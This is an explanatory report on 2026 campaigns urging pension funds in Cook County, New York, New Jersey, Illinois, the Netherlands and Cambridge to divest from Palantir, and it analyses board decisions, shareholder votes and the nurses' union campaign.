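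From the rally on August 27 through December 5, 2026, the retirement board and its staff made no known public statement about the nurses' demand, and the board held no known vote on it. This is weak evidence of what the trustees think, because few reporters covered the campaign in Chicago and there is no published account of anyone asking the board for comment.

The union announced on November 17 that the nurses would rally before a meeting of the trustees' investment committee and then speak at it. The committee was a sensible choice because all nine trustees sit on it and it makes recommendations on investment policy. The nurses also planned to talk about fiduciary duty, which none of the reported speakers had done in August. Neither their remarks nor any reply from the trustees is known to have been published.

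The trustees may also have discussed Palantir in private. The Open Meetings Act lets public bodies close a meeting to discuss buying or selling investments, but they must take any final vote in the open. Staff or the consultant could be studying the question without having announced it.

The answer may eventually appear in the minutes. The board's secretary must keep a complete record of its meetings, according to Counsel Stack's *Illinois Statutes* (2026). But a public body can wait until its second regular meeting afterward to approve the minutes, and then has ten days to post them online. For a board that meets monthly, the minutes of a November meeting might not appear until late January 2027.

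## New York, New Jersey and the Illinois state board

Cook County's trustees have not said publicly why they own Palantir stock, but officials at some larger funds have. In early 2026 Sludge asked eight state pension funds how they reconciled owning the stock with their policies on human rights and corporate governance. None said it was considering divestment or stepping up its review of the company, and only New York State's fund said it had been in touch with Palantir.

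California's two big funds gave general answers. CalPERS, which had nearly $734 million of Palantir in a $560 billion portfolio, said it invests in the whole stock market and generally doesn't comment on individual holdings. Its principles recommend one vote per share, which Palantir doesn't offer. CalSTRS, the state teachers' fund, had nearly $624 million and said it takes a long-term view and follows its policies. But in 2018, after a narrow vote, CalSTRS sold its shares in two private prison companies, CoreCivic and GEO Group. Its trustees evidently don't think fiduciary duty rules out every sale of this kind.

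### New York State

The New York State Common Retirement Fund held more than $413 million of Palantir stock, according to figures Sludge published in March 2026. That is about 2.3 million shares at the end-of-2025 price. Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, oversees the fund. Raj Goyle and Drew Warshaw, who challenged him for the Democratic nomination in the 2026 election, both promised to sell the Palantir shares.

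Goyle's campaign also questioned how the fund had come to own so much Palantir stock. The local news article *Petition calls for pension divestment from Palantir* reports the campaign's count of about 1.08 million shares at the end of March 2025 and about 2.4 million six months later. Goyle said the increase showed active decisions by the comptroller's office. The office told Sludge that the shares were in passive index funds and that nobody had actively chosen them.

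The campaign valued the March holding at $180 million, which is probably a mistake, because it implies a price of $167 a share, about twice the market price at the time. The number of shares is a more useful measure, and it more than doubled. The rising price can't explain that increase, because an index fund doesn't have to buy more of a stock when its price rises, since the shares it already owns become more valuable. The fund may have moved money into index portfolios from elsewhere, which would make both sides partly right, but there is no known public explanation.

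Matt Sweeney, a spokesman for DiNapoli, explained to Sludge why the fund would not sell its Palantir stock. He said it could divest only if there was a financial case for it, and that divesting because of political beliefs would violate state retirement law. DiNapoli does agree with much of the protesters' criticism of ICE. Sweeney said the comptroller "categorically condemns" what Sweeney called the agency's terror campaign against immigrant communities.

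Instead, DiNapoli wrote to 22 companies with reported ICE contracts, including Amazon and Microsoft, to ask how they were handling the risks. In a letter to Alex Karp at Palantir dated January 23, 2026, he asked what the company does for ICE and how it manages possible human rights violations. In an extract published in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *NY State Common Retirement Fund responds regarding its investment in Palantir* (2026), DiNapoli warned that public controversy could hurt shareholders and that changes in immigration policy or government budgets could make revenue unstable. Supporters of divestment cite the same risks as reasons to sell.

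The fund told the Centre in May that it had "since engaged with the company on the substance of the letter". Neither side is known to have published what Palantir said, so outsiders can't judge whether the exchange achieved anything. At Palantir's annual meeting in June, the fund presented a proposal for regular reports on the company's political spending, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Palantir's board opposed the proposal. No sale of the state's holding is known as of December 5, 2026.

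### New York City

Mark Levine, the city comptroller, advises five pension systems that had about $311 billion in February 2026. The size of their Palantir stake is less clear than the state's. Bloomberg Law's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026) put the combined exposure of New York's city and state pension funds at $900 million. Subtracting the state fund's $413 million leaves about $487 million for the city. If Bloomberg also counted the state teachers' fund, which held $326.5 million in Palantir, the city's stake was about $160 million.

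In the letter of February 4, published by the New York City Comptroller, Levine asked Palantir's independent directors to commission an outside assessment of the human rights risks in its work for ICE and the Department of Homeland Security, and to publish whatever was not proprietary. Levine did not propose selling Palantir stock. Levine mentioned recent fatal shootings in Minneapolis and reports that Palantir employees were worried about the ICE contracts, which could make it harder to keep and recruit staff. Levine also noted that Airbnb and Uber had commissioned similar outside assessments.

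Levine also complained that the board had no lead independent director and that Palantir had not said who chaired its governance committee. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which it sent shareholders in April before the annual meeting, names a chair for the audit committee but lists the governance committee's two members without naming a chair.

Levine asked for a written response, but Palantir is not known to have published one. The company did not reply when Sludge asked how it would answer requests like Levine's. Its directors refused a very similar request from other shareholders.

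### The human rights proposals

Two religious investors put proposals on the ballot for Palantir's annual meeting on June 3, 2026. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, wanted Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment of its products and services. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) wanted an independent report on how the company checks whether customers use its defense software in ways that violate human rights or the laws of war.

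Palantir's directors recommended voting against both proposals. They said the proposals relied on misunderstandings, because Palantir sells software and does not sell personal data. They also addressed Gaza, which the company had not mentioned in its letter to EFF. They said Palantir had no role in developing the automated targeting systems that Israel's military has allegedly used there, and that those systems either predated the company's partnership with the Israel Ministry of Defense or were independent of it. This denial covers only those systems and does not explain what the ministry uses Palantir's software for.

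The directors also argued that a report would be of little use. They said Palantir already screens its customers and has refused to work with some government agencies, for example in China. In their view, an outside assessor could not examine Palantir's most sensitive work without making the company break contracts and laws, and would tell shareholders nothing important that was not already public.

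Secrecy is an obstacle to reviewing classified military work. But the directors also acknowledged that confidentiality may give investors less insight into parts of the business, so it is hard to believe that public information is already enough. The sisters had allowed Palantir to leave out proprietary information. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which worked with them on the proposal, argues that confidentiality can limit what a company publishes but does not excuse it from making an assessment. Palantir could at least assess applications such as ELITE, since much about how ICE uses it is already public.

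Both proposals failed. The official result for the sisters' proposal was 12.47 percent in favor, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, a page from PRI, an international investor network. The supporters included New York City's five pension systems, CalPERS, Norway's central bank and the Illinois State Treasurer.

### How the founders' votes work

Palantir has three classes of shares. Class A shares, the kind pension funds buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class F shares, which exist only for the founders Karp, Thiel and Cohen, have no fixed number of votes on a shareholder proposal. Palantir counts the votes present at the meeting and gives the Class F shares however many are needed to bring the founders' total to 49.999999 percent.

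The founders own about 7 percent of Palantir's shares, based on the proxy statement's April 2026 figures. They keep this voting power as long as they together hold at least 100 million shares or similar securities, a little over 4 percent of the current share count.

If the other shareholders have 1.5 billion votes at a meeting, the founders get almost exactly 1.5 billion too. A proposal the founders oppose can then pass only if nearly every other vote is in favor. About 30 of those votes against it would be enough to defeat it, and abstentions count as votes against. Even if a proposal of this kind passed, it would only be a request to the directors.

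The class F shares vote as a block, as at least two of the three founders, Karp, Thiel and Cohen, choose. About two thirds of the founders' other shares must vote the same way, and Thiel can vote the remaining third independently. An investor who wants to win a vote at Palantir therefore has to persuade two of the founders, and would then need very little outside support.

### How much outside support the proposal had

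Investor Advocates says that 56 percent of "non-insider" shareholders supported the sisters' proposal and calls this a resounding victory, but the figure appears to be wrong. If the founders had half the votes and cast them all against the proposal, support among other shareholders was about 25 percent, twice the official result. The 56 percent figure and the official result could both be right only if most outside shareholders had abstained.

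The error probably comes from the changing number of Class F votes. Investor Advocates says it subtracted all the Class F shares, along with the insiders' other shares, before calculating the percentage. According to the proxy statement, the Class F shares can have up to 1.27 billion votes, but only when every other share votes. With 1.5 billion outside votes, they would have about 480 million.

The difference could explain most of the gap. In the same example, a result of 12.47 percent would mean 374 million votes in favor, or 25 percent of the 1.5 billion outside votes. Subtracting the maximum number of Class F votes would leave only about 720 million outside votes, so the same 374 million would appear to be 52 percent. Investor Advocates also used a table of insiders' holdings that includes stock options, which carry no votes until exercised.

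A quarter of the outside vote is still a significant protest. According to Investor Advocates, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode, which run many of the largest index funds, together own more than 22 percent of Palantir. Investor Advocates cites research showing that BlackRock and Vanguard opposed nearly every shareholder proposal in 2025, but it had no conclusive evidence of how they voted on this one.

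Cook County's 2020 investment policy leaves shareholder voting to the fund's outside managers. If the policy was still in force in June, those managers decided how the fund voted on the sisters' proposal. Trustees who preferred engagement to divestment would first need to tell the managers how to vote or take back the votes.

Sister Susan Francois, who led the effort, told Global Sisters Report (2026) that winning was not the only aim, because a strong vote could bring Palantir back into talks about its human rights policies. There is little sign that the vote did so, since Palantir still refused to carry out the assessment and the sisters filed the proposal again in October for the 2027 meeting.

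The New York funds can question Palantir but have almost no power to force an answer. The reasons some economists give for preferring shareholder votes to selling are weak at a company like Palantir. Still, engagement has made its directors put their position on Gaza and ICE in writing, which a quiet sale would not have done.

### The demand in New Jersey

New Jersey's State Investment Council sets the policies for investing the state's pension money. Immigrant advocates had been pressing it to drop Palantir for months by January, when *Activists want NJ pension fund to drop tech firm over ICE ties* (Nieto-Munoz, 2026) reported on the campaign. In a February 17 letter, New Jersey congressman Robert Menendez urged the council to give the objections "full and fair consideration" but did not explicitly ask it to sell (Office of Rep. Menendez, 2026).

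State legislators went further and called for divestment, as Insider NJ's *State Elected Officials Urge New Jersey Pension Funds to Divest* reported. They were responding to a study that accused the council of violating its own policy on environmental, social and governance risks. According to CWA District 1, the study came from the immigrant advocacy group Make the Road New Jersey and the research group LittleSis.

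CWA District 1, which says it has roughly 70,000 members in New Jersey, also wanted the fund to sell all its Palantir stock. The union's figure for the stake, more than $138 million, matches the fund's federal filing for the end of 2025. The stake was about 0.16 percent of the $84.1 billion pension fund described in the New Jersey Division of Investment's *Annual Meeting* (2026), a slightly smaller share than the nurses' estimate implies for Cook County.

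The union made a moral case and a financial one, which was missing from the reported speeches in Chicago. It said that Palantir's shares were priced far above what its revenue could justify, that their price "lurches on single headlines", and that the company depends on the government contracts most exposed to lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. It also cited an earlier action by New Jersey.

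### Whether the GEO Group sale is a precedent

GEO Group runs Delaney Hall, an ICE detention center in Newark. CWA District 1 says that the State Investment Council sold its stake in GEO in June 2026, and that the state Treasury attributed the sale to financial concerns that had changed the risk of the investment. The union sees "no principled reason" to treat Palantir differently.

New Jersey sold corporate bonds worth a little over $800,000, according to The Jersey Bee's *New Jersey’s public worker pension fund sold Geo Group Inc. corporate bonds*. The Palantir holding was about 170 times larger and consisted of shares. A bond is a loan that normally returns at most the original amount plus interest, so a bondholder has little to gain by waiting if the borrower starts to look riskier. A shareholder could lose more by waiting, but could also benefit if the company grows.

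Palantir and GEO do share a political risk. Palantir got more than half its revenue from government contracts in 2025, according to Sludge, and a future administration could cut both companies' immigration work. DiNapoli made the same point about government revenue in his New York letter, so the union is right to treat this as a financial question.

But according to the union, the Treasury explained its decision by saying that GEO's risk had changed. Palantir's business was growing quickly when the union made its demand. Quartr put its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $1.63 billion, up 85 percent from a year earlier, and its profit at $871 million. The main danger for shareholders was that they had paid too much for this growth, which would have been a reason for caution in 2025 as well.

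The union is also right that the price is unstable, but volatility is mainly a reason to keep a holding small, and this one is already small at 0.16 percent.

The GEO sale therefore supports the union's argument only in part. New Jersey was willing to sell an investment in an ICE contractor when it had a financial reason. To apply the same reasoning to Palantir, the union would need evidence that the company's prospects had worsened, such as the loss of a major contract or a court ruling against one of its systems. The Treasury's full analysis of GEO might reveal a closer parallel, but the public explanation is too brief to show one.

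New Jersey's history with GEO also shows that a state can sell a stake and later reinvest. The state sold a $1.3 million stake after the American Federation of Teachers published a critical report on private prisons, according to Chief Investment Officer's *New Jersey Pension Fund Axes Stake in Private Prison Contractor*. A Treasury spokeswoman said at the time that the stake was inconsistent with the state's fiduciary responsibility. Explore New Jersey's *Danielsen Demands Immediate Review of State Pension Investment* reports that Joe Danielsen, a state assemblyman, later demanded to know how pension money had gone back into GEO despite a 2018 promise to divest.

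A law would be harder to reverse. Nieto-Munoz notes that New Jersey has already forced its pension fund to stop investing in companies that boycott Israel or have financial ties to Russia and Iran. Legislators who object to Palantir could try to add a similar rule. The council is not known to have answered CWA District 1. The pension fund still owned Palantir shares at the end of September 2026, and no sale is known since then.

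### The Illinois State Board of Investment

The Illinois State Board of Investment, also in downtown Chicago, has faced protests for longer than the Cook County Pension Fund. It manages about $29 billion for state retirement systems, and its trustees include the state treasurer, Michael Frerichs, and the state comptroller, Susana Mendoza. The board is separate from the county fund and does not invest the county nurses' pension money, so selling its Palantir shares would not affect the county's.

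Lamkin reports that the Palestinian Community Network organized protests at eight quarterly meetings of the state board in a row, the eighth on September 28, 2026. The protesters want the board to divest from companies they call war manufacturers, including Palantir and Motorola, and to stop buying Israeli bonds. Lamkin says Motorola sells walkie-talkies to the Israeli military.

The board's minutes support part of this account. The Illinois State Board of Investment's *Board Minutes September 2025* (2025) record that members of a group called Illinois Divest disrupted that meeting and then left. The *December 2025 Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that members of the group stopped the December meeting until state police removed them. The *March 2026 Board Minutes* (2026) mention no disruption, although several people spoke in favor of divestment.

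At the September 2026 protest, the board let in 20 people while close to 100 demonstrated outside. Lamkin, an activist, calls the limit "a clear violation" of the Illinois Open Meetings Act, but no court is known to have ruled on it. Its legality could depend on the size of the room and whether the board offered another way to follow the meeting.

These protests have been mainly about Israel, while the nurses talk more about ICE and hospitals. In March 2026 two speakers also objected to companies that work with immigration agencies, but the minutes do not name Palantir. Representatives of the Jewish United Fund, the Simon Wiesenthal Center and Stand with Us Midwest also spoke, either thanking the board or supporting its investments in Israeli bonds.

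One of the March speakers who wanted divestment, a library worker, was not in a state pension plan. The county nurses are in a stronger position because the trustees they are asking to divest manage the nurses' own retirement money.

### The claim that the state's stake tripled

Husam Marajda of the Palestinian Community Network told the nurses' August rally that the state board had tripled its investment in Palantir since 2025. No known public data on the holding confirms this, and Lamkin's September article does not repeat the claim.

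The claim could be true even if the board did not buy many shares. Palantir shares cost about $76 at the end of 2024, a price calculated from the annual investment returns in the company's proxy statement and the share price at the end of 2025. By the end of September 2026 they cost about $187, roughly two and a half times as much. An unchanged holding would have grown by the same proportion, so the board would have needed only about 21 percent more shares to triple the holding's value.

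If Marajda was comparing August 2026 with the end of 2025, the board must have bought much more Palantir stock, because the price was only slightly higher at the end of September than at the start of the year. It is unclear from the reported claim whether the number of shares tripled, which would suggest that somebody chose to invest more in Palantir, or their value tripled since the start of 2025, which would mostly reflect the rise in the share price.

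### The state board's response

As far as is known, the state board has not publicly answered the demand. At the December 2025 meeting, Noura Ebrahim asked for a dialogue about divesting from Israel and handed over research for the trustees. The March minutes include no reply to any speaker and no vote on divestment. The trustees spent about an hour and a half in a closed session on specific investments and could have discussed divestment there.

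Protesters had hoped to confront Frerichs in September, but the treasurer did not attend. Investor Advocates lists the Illinois State Treasurer among the investors that supported the sisters' human rights proposal in June, so Frerichs's office has backed at least one attempt to engage with Palantir, separately from the board. How the board voted its own shares is not known.

The protesters planned to return for the board's next meeting on December 8, 2026. After two years of protests, there was still no known decision to sell.

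## Two decisions to divest: ABP and Cambridge

In 2026 two public bodies came close to doing what the nurses want from Cook County. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its Palantir shares, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for the city to divest. But ABP has not said it sold the shares because of Palantir's conduct, and the Cambridge council does not run the pension fund that holds the city's Palantir shares.

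### How ABP's sale became known

ABP invests the pensions of around three million Dutch civil servants, police officers, healthcare workers, soldiers and university employees, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Pension fund ABP dumped US government bonds*. In January 2026 the Dutch investigative site Follow the Money reported that the fund had €825 million in Palantir. That was about 0.16 percent of ABP's roughly €530 billion in assets, a slightly smaller share than the nurses' estimate implies for Cook County.

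ABP had sold its Palantir shares by April 2, when Dutch News' *Dutch civil service pension fund has ditched its Palantir stake* (2026) reported that a spokesman had confirmed the sale. The newspaper Financieele Dagblad had noticed that Palantir was missing from ABP's latest published list of investments. ABP does not appear to have announced the sale itself or to have publicly banned Palantir from its portfolio.

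The spokesman said that ABP "weighs up returns, risk, costs, and how sustainable and responsible an investment is". That describes how the fund makes every decision, not why it made this one. NL Times' *Dutch pension fund divests from Palantir citing social responsibility* (2026) adds that ABP would not comment on individual companies, so the headline gives a reason that the fund did not confirm. El Boujdaini, a Dutch member of parliament, went further in written questions that month, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Boujdaini (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), which asked the government about ABP's decision to leave Palantir "because of concerns" over human rights.

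Public criticism may have prompted the sale, as Dutch News suggests, but the known dates don't confirm this. NL Times reported in April that ABP had held the €825 million stake six months earlier, around the start of October 2025. ABP could have sold at any time between then and the publication of the new list, possibly before Follow the Money's report appeared. It may also have sold for financial reasons, since Palantir's share price fell about 18 percent in the first three months of 2026.

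The Norwegian investor Storebrand gave much clearer reasons for selling its Palantir shares in 2024, citing the company's sales to Israel "for use in occupied Palestinian territories", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investor pressure on Palantir builds*. Like ABP, the investment firm Cardano was a large European seller. The Centre reports that Cardano reclassified some companies under its sustainability rules and removed 5.9 million Palantir shares, 89 percent of its holding, in early 2026. Those shares were worth about $860 million at the end of March.

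### The rule ABP applied

ABP had a written policy that allowed this sale, whatever the reason for it. ABP's *Sustainable and responsible investment policy* (2024) took effect two years before the sale became public. Under the policy, the fund checks whether each investment's expected return justifies its risk and also sets sustainability conditions. The Dutch version, ABP (2024), lists labor rights, human rights and corporate governance among the risks the fund considers. It also states that responsible investment does not come at the expense of the portfolio's balance of risk and return.

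ABP used the policy to choose its companies afresh. Dutch News' *Dutch pension fund ABP sold Meta and Alphabet as well as Tesla* (2025) reported that the fund sold some 900 of its about 2,000 positions, including its shares in Alphabet, Meta and Tesla. Those three fell short particularly on governance. Because ABP had dropped nearly half its companies, selling one more was routine, and the trustees did not need a new procedure.

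But ABP still had to decide to sell Palantir, because the policy did not exclude it automatically. The fund still held €825 million in the company about a year after selling Meta and Alphabet, even though Palantir's three founders control nearly half the votes. Either Palantir had passed the governance test or ABP had given other factors more weight.

In 2025 ABP sold its shares in Caterpillar because the company kept selling bulldozers to Israel, where they are used to demolish Palestinian homes, according to Dutch News. That makes it more plausible that ABP also had an ethical reason for selling its Palantir shares, but doesn't prove it.

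The Wynia's Week opinion article *ABP heeft zich een cultuur aangemeten waarin duurzaamheid belangrijker is dan rendement* argues that under its broader policy, ABP now puts sustainability ahead of returns. It cites weak results at APG, the company that invests ABP's money, and says that 3.0 percentage points of a 3.5-point shortfall arose in 2025, the year after the overhaul. The timing is suggestive, but many other things affect a year's returns. Selling Palantir can't explain much of the shortfall, because ABP still owned the shares for most of 2025.

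Selling Palantir alone was a small financial risk for ABP. If it sold at the end of March, it missed a rise of about 28 percent by the end of September. Palantir made up 0.16 percent of the fund, so the missed gain was a little over 0.04 percent of its assets, before counting exchange rates or returns on the replacement investments. ABP's *Quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026) also shows assets equal to 119.1 percent of its pension obligations, so it had more room for a mistake than Cook County, where the ratio is about 66 percent. Dutch and American funds value their obligations differently, but that doesn't explain all of such a wide gap.

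### The proposal in Cambridge

Cambridge is a city of about 123,000 people next to Boston. On October 19, 2026, city councilors Ayah Al-Zubi and Jivan Sobrinho-Wheeler introduced two orders, one to divest from companies tied to Israel's treatment of Palestinians and one to study boycotting them in city contracts. The divestment order relied on a list from the American Friends Service Committee, the Quaker organization that also campaigns against Palantir's hospital business.

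The figures came from a report by an activist group, Cambridge for Palestine, which identified nearly $24 million invested in listed companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Hundreds Weigh In on Cambridge Proposals to Boycott, Divest From Companies* (2026). The city's pension fund held $2.6 million in Palantir and $18.2 million in weapons manufacturers, and a separate trust for retirees' other benefits held $3 million in GE Aerospace. The sponsors said the listed companies made up only about 1 percent of the pension fund, which would put Palantir's share at a little over a tenth of 1 percent.

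More than 260 people spoke about the orders during six hours of public comment, roughly 165 in favor and more than 100 against. Vice Mayor Burhan Azeem and Councilor Patty Nolan then used a procedural right to postpone the debate.

### What the council passed

The council approved an amended divestment order by five votes to four on Wednesday, October 28. Azeem's version dropped the Quaker group's list and named five companies: Palantir, Elbit Systems, Lockheed Martin, GE Aerospace and Boeing. It also stated that the council was not endorsing the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement, which campaigns for economic pressure on Israel. *Council passes divestment order, won't call for boycott* (Petersen, 2026) reports that the city must develop its own divestment list, so more companies may be added.

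Councilor Marc McGovern added a clause giving other reasons to divest. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge City Council Narrowly Votes to Divest from Companies Tied to Israel* (2026), the clause stated that the five companies had "been found to be complicit" in genocide by a militia in Sudan, had armed Congolese militias accused of abuses, and held "multi-billion-dollar contracts" with ICE.

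The clause brought the order closer to the nurses' complaint, but its wording about Palantir is inaccurate. The contracts behind ICE's Palantir systems are worth about $160 million by one published count, and even the company's agreement with the whole Department of Homeland Security is capped at $1 billion. If a pension board copied this wording into its own resolution, opponents could easily attack the error.

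Azeem decided both votes. He supported divestment but joined its four opponents to defeat the boycott order, also by five votes to four. The boycott order would only have sent a proposal to committee and asked for a legal analysis, but it concerned contracts the city used, including those with Motorola Solutions. Councilors worried about lawsuits, and Nolan feared that a boycott would hurt Palestinians who do business in the West Bank.

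### The arguments over singling out Israel

Opponents objected mainly that the order applied to one country. Councilor Timothy Flaherty called it "an exercise that would single out Jewish people". Nolan said it would endanger residents, attract attacks from the Trump administration and make the council "complicit in rising antisemitism". Several members of the public had also said that divestment could seem antisemitic, and others thought a city should stay out of foreign conflicts.

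Nolan, Flaherty and Councilor Denise Simmons offered an alternative that named no country. It would have had city staff write a "uniform, evidence-based divestment policy" covering crimes against humanity, war crimes, terrorism, human trafficking and unlawful displacement. Nolan and Simmons (2026) had made the same case the day before the vote in a local newspaper article, *In divestment debate, human rights must be a single standard*. Councilor Cathie Zusy supported the alternative, but it failed by one vote.

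Al-Zubi replied that the unequal treatment favored Israel. *‘Genocide’ and ‘apartheid’* (Edelson, 2026), an article for the Israeli news site Ynet, reports her saying that the United States imposes sanctions on China, Iran, Russia and Syria but gives Israel a "blank check". She also said, "This is the worst atrocity of our lifetimes, and we are invested in it." Azeem disliked city councils taking positions on foreign policy, but thought it would be wrong to stop at this conflict after years of doing so. Cambridge had voted in 1980 to divest over apartheid in South Africa.

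Mayor Sumbul Siddiqui argued that the council's inability to solve a problem alone was no reason to be complicit in it. *Cambridge Should Divest* (2026), a Harvard Crimson editorial, argued on democratic grounds that residents who object to how their city invests have nowhere better to turn than their city government.

The demand for a single standard is reasonable, and the final order met it only partly. McGovern's clause mentions other conflicts, but the council chose the companies first and added those conflicts afterward. A general rule would have been fairer to the companies and easier to defend, but it would have delayed any decision on Palantir until staff had written and applied the policy. The sponsors could fairly see that delay as a way of avoiding the question.

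Police unions opposed both council orders in a letter (Cambridge Day, *Police unions object to divestment-related policy orders*, 2026). Police officers belong to the city's retirement system, so unions representing some of the people whose pensions were at issue argued against divestment.

### Whether the order binds the retirement board

The Cambridge order almost certainly urges the pension fund to sell rather than requiring it to. In early coverage, the Harvard Crimson wrote that the original version would "require" the fund to divest, and reported the final vote as a decision to divest city funds. Edelson describes the approved measure as "calling on" the pension funds to stop investing, with a city list they could use when considering divestment. Edelson's account fits better with how Cambridge runs its pensions.

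A separate retirement board with five voting members makes the fund's decisions. The Cambridge Retirement Board's *Minutes of the meeting held on April 6, 2026* (2026) show that it asked its own investment consultant for advice, voted to dismiss a law firm, and voted to raise pensions by 3 percent after sending the city council written notice. The minutes mention a council order about social media platforms only in a list of documents the board reviewed, and they record no vote on it. The divestment order could end up in a similar list.

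Other Massachusetts cities have met the same limit. Medford's council passed a divestment ordinance in August 2025, covering weapons, fossil fuels, private prisons and human rights violations. An ordinance is a local law and therefore stronger than a policy order, but WBUR's *Medford City Council passes sweeping divestment ordinance* (2025) reports a councilor's view that even an ordinance could not apply to the city's retirement fund. Medford has since been sued in federal court by plaintiffs who call the ordinance an unconstitutional boycott of Israel. A magistrate judge recommended dismissing the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring it, so the recommendation does not settle whether the ordinance is constitutional.

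Neighboring Somerville went further than Cambridge on November 12, when its council voted 10–1 for an ordinance restricting both investments and contracts. Levy (2026), in *Somerville passes order 10-1 that cuts off taxpayer money from businesses*, reports that 55 percent of voters had backed a nonbinding ballot question on the subject a year earlier. An organizer told Levy that the vote followed three years of work.

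The council can most easily change the investments made with the city's own money, but the reported ones are in GE and Boeing. All $2.6 million of the known Palantir holding is in the pension fund.

As of December 5, 2026, the Cambridge Retirement Board is not known to have voted on the order or sold any Palantir shares. Its minutes become final only after the board approves them at a later meeting, so a November discussion might not be public yet. If the retirement fund owns Palantir through a pooled fund, the board might support the order but be unable to carry it out directly.

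### What Cook County has

Cook County has part of what made ABP's sale possible. Its 2020 investment policy lists sustainability factors similar to ABP's and includes the Sudan rule, but it does not set conditions that every company must meet to stay in the portfolio. The trustees would therefore have to treat Palantir as a special case or write a general rule first.

Copying ABP's governance test would give the trustees a reason for selling that has little to do with immigration or Gaza. But if they applied the test consistently, it would probably exclude Alphabet and Meta too. Both are far larger than Palantir in any index of US stocks, so the fund would take a much bigger risk to avoid a small holding in Palantir. A rule limited to serious legal and human rights risks would affect fewer companies, though the trustees would need good evidence to apply it.

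Like Cambridge, Cook County has an elected legislature, but its Board of Commissioners is not known to have voted on Palantir. A resolution from the commissioners would put public pressure on the pension fund's trustees but would not bind them. It might have some influence, because the county has to make up the fund's losses.

The nurses have an advantage over the Cambridge campaigners because they have taken their demand to the body that controls the shares. Five of its nine trustees could order a sale. The Cambridge council, by contrast, used its five votes to send a request to another board.

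## How the pension demand fits the union's campaign

National Nurses United spent most of 2026 pressing hospitals and politicians to break with Palantir, and turned to pension funds late. The Cook County Pension Fund is the only investor it is known to have singled out. The campaign's clearest results have come from politicians, several of whom gave up donations. No hospital or pension fund is known to have canceled a contract or sold shares because of the campaign.

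### From a vigil to a national campaign

The campaign grew out of the union's opposition to ICE. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, a registered nurse who was observing them, and the union's members held dozens of vigils. The union called another for February 5 near Palantir's campus in Palo Alto, California, with two local groups, Silicon Valley Rising Action and Bay Resistance. National Nurses United announced that vigil in *Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir*, which already contains the main complaints raised in August, about Medicaid data, HCA's scheduling software and the war in Gaza, but no demand of investors.

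Pretti's death was only indirectly connected to Palantir. He was a bystander, and there is no known evidence that agents used Palantir's software to find him. The union argued that the company supplied and profited from the wider crackdown in which he died.

Opposing Palantir was also only one part of the union's work on immigration. On February 19, its members protested in eight states to demand that Congress stop funding ICE and Customs and Border Protection (Aere, 2026, *Anti-ICE protests staged by nurses' union at San Diego County hospitals*).

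From March to July, the union mostly protested against Palantir in one place at a time, including San Diego, Nashville, Portland, St. Louis and Chicago. Its largest coordinated action against the company took place in eight cities on August 27. Cathy Kennedy, one of the union's presidents, told the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar that nurses filled two buses from Sacramento to Palo Alto.

Several of the cities had an obvious local target. Palantir has offices in Palo Alto, HCA runs a hospital in Asheville, and MaineHealth is based in Portland. Cook County's hospitals are not known to use Palantir, which may be why the Chicago rally went to the pension fund instead.

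*Nurses Across US Demand Hospitals Cut Ties With Palantir* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the union followed this with a "global week of action" from September 28, coordinated with health workers in Britain. British campaigners want the National Health Service in England to end its contract with Palantir. The contract comes up for review in February 2027, a deadline the American campaign lacks, and Amnesty International UK says local health bodies can decline to use the software before then.

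On September 30, nurses marched through San Francisco to an ICE building. Gazetteer SF reported hundreds of marchers. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, president of the California Nurses Association, estimated 1,500, or nearly everyone at the union convention nearby. The protest was large by either count, but it is easier to recruit marchers at a convention than to bring nurses out on an ordinary working day.

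The latest known step came on November 17, when the union announced that nurses would speak to the Cook County retirement board's investment committee.

### Hospitals

The union wants hospitals to cancel their Palantir contracts and, until they do, to explain what the software does and who can see the data. Nurses should have more leverage over hospitals than over anyone else, because a hospital can't operate without them.

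At HCA, that leverage is limited because the union's affiliate represents nurses at only 19 of roughly 190 hospitals. Even if all 19 won an exemption, HCA could keep its scheduling software almost everywhere. The union planned to hand out flyers on April 18 outside a Nashville gala named for the family behind HCA. Nurses had protested at the event for years over staffing and service cuts, and National Nurses United added Palantir to that dispute. HCA is not known to have changed anything in response.

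Contract negotiations offer a better route. In February, after a long strike, more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian, members of the union's New York affiliate, reached a tentative agreement that included raises and safeguards on AI (Peltz, 2026). Such safeguards limit how a hospital may use software from any supplier. They would not necessarily remove Palantir, but they could address the complaint that machines are replacing nurses' judgment.

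Legislation could do the same for a whole state. The California Nurses Association sponsored two bills on AI in health care that California's legislature passed in September, and it urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign them, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses from Kaiser and Sutter systems plan joint protest in Oakland* (2026).

Nurses at Maine Medical Center, MaineHealth's main hospital, were in a weaker position. According to National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine January-February-March 2026* (2026), they had ratified a three-year contract on January 7. That was almost four months before their first known press conference about Palantir. American union contracts usually prohibit strikes while in force. The nurses could still hold rallies and collect signatures, but they had probably lost their best chance to make Palantir part of a settlement.

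According to Bangor Daily News (2026), nurse Andrew Gesler complained at that May 1 press conference that MaineHealth had not provided more information about the contract, and he worried about patients' personal data. MaineHealth refused the union's demands in a July 13 letter. It also turned down several requests to release details of the contract, according to National Nurses United's *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*.

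On July 22, the day before another rally, MaineHealth (2026) publicly explained what it uses Palantir for. The software looks for patterns in insurers' claim denials and compares them with the insurers' own policies, so that MaineHealth can challenge denials faster. MaineHealth said this had helped overturn denials for thousands of patients. It also said that it uses the software for nothing else, that the software plays no part in clinical decisions, and that MaineHealth keeps control of the data.

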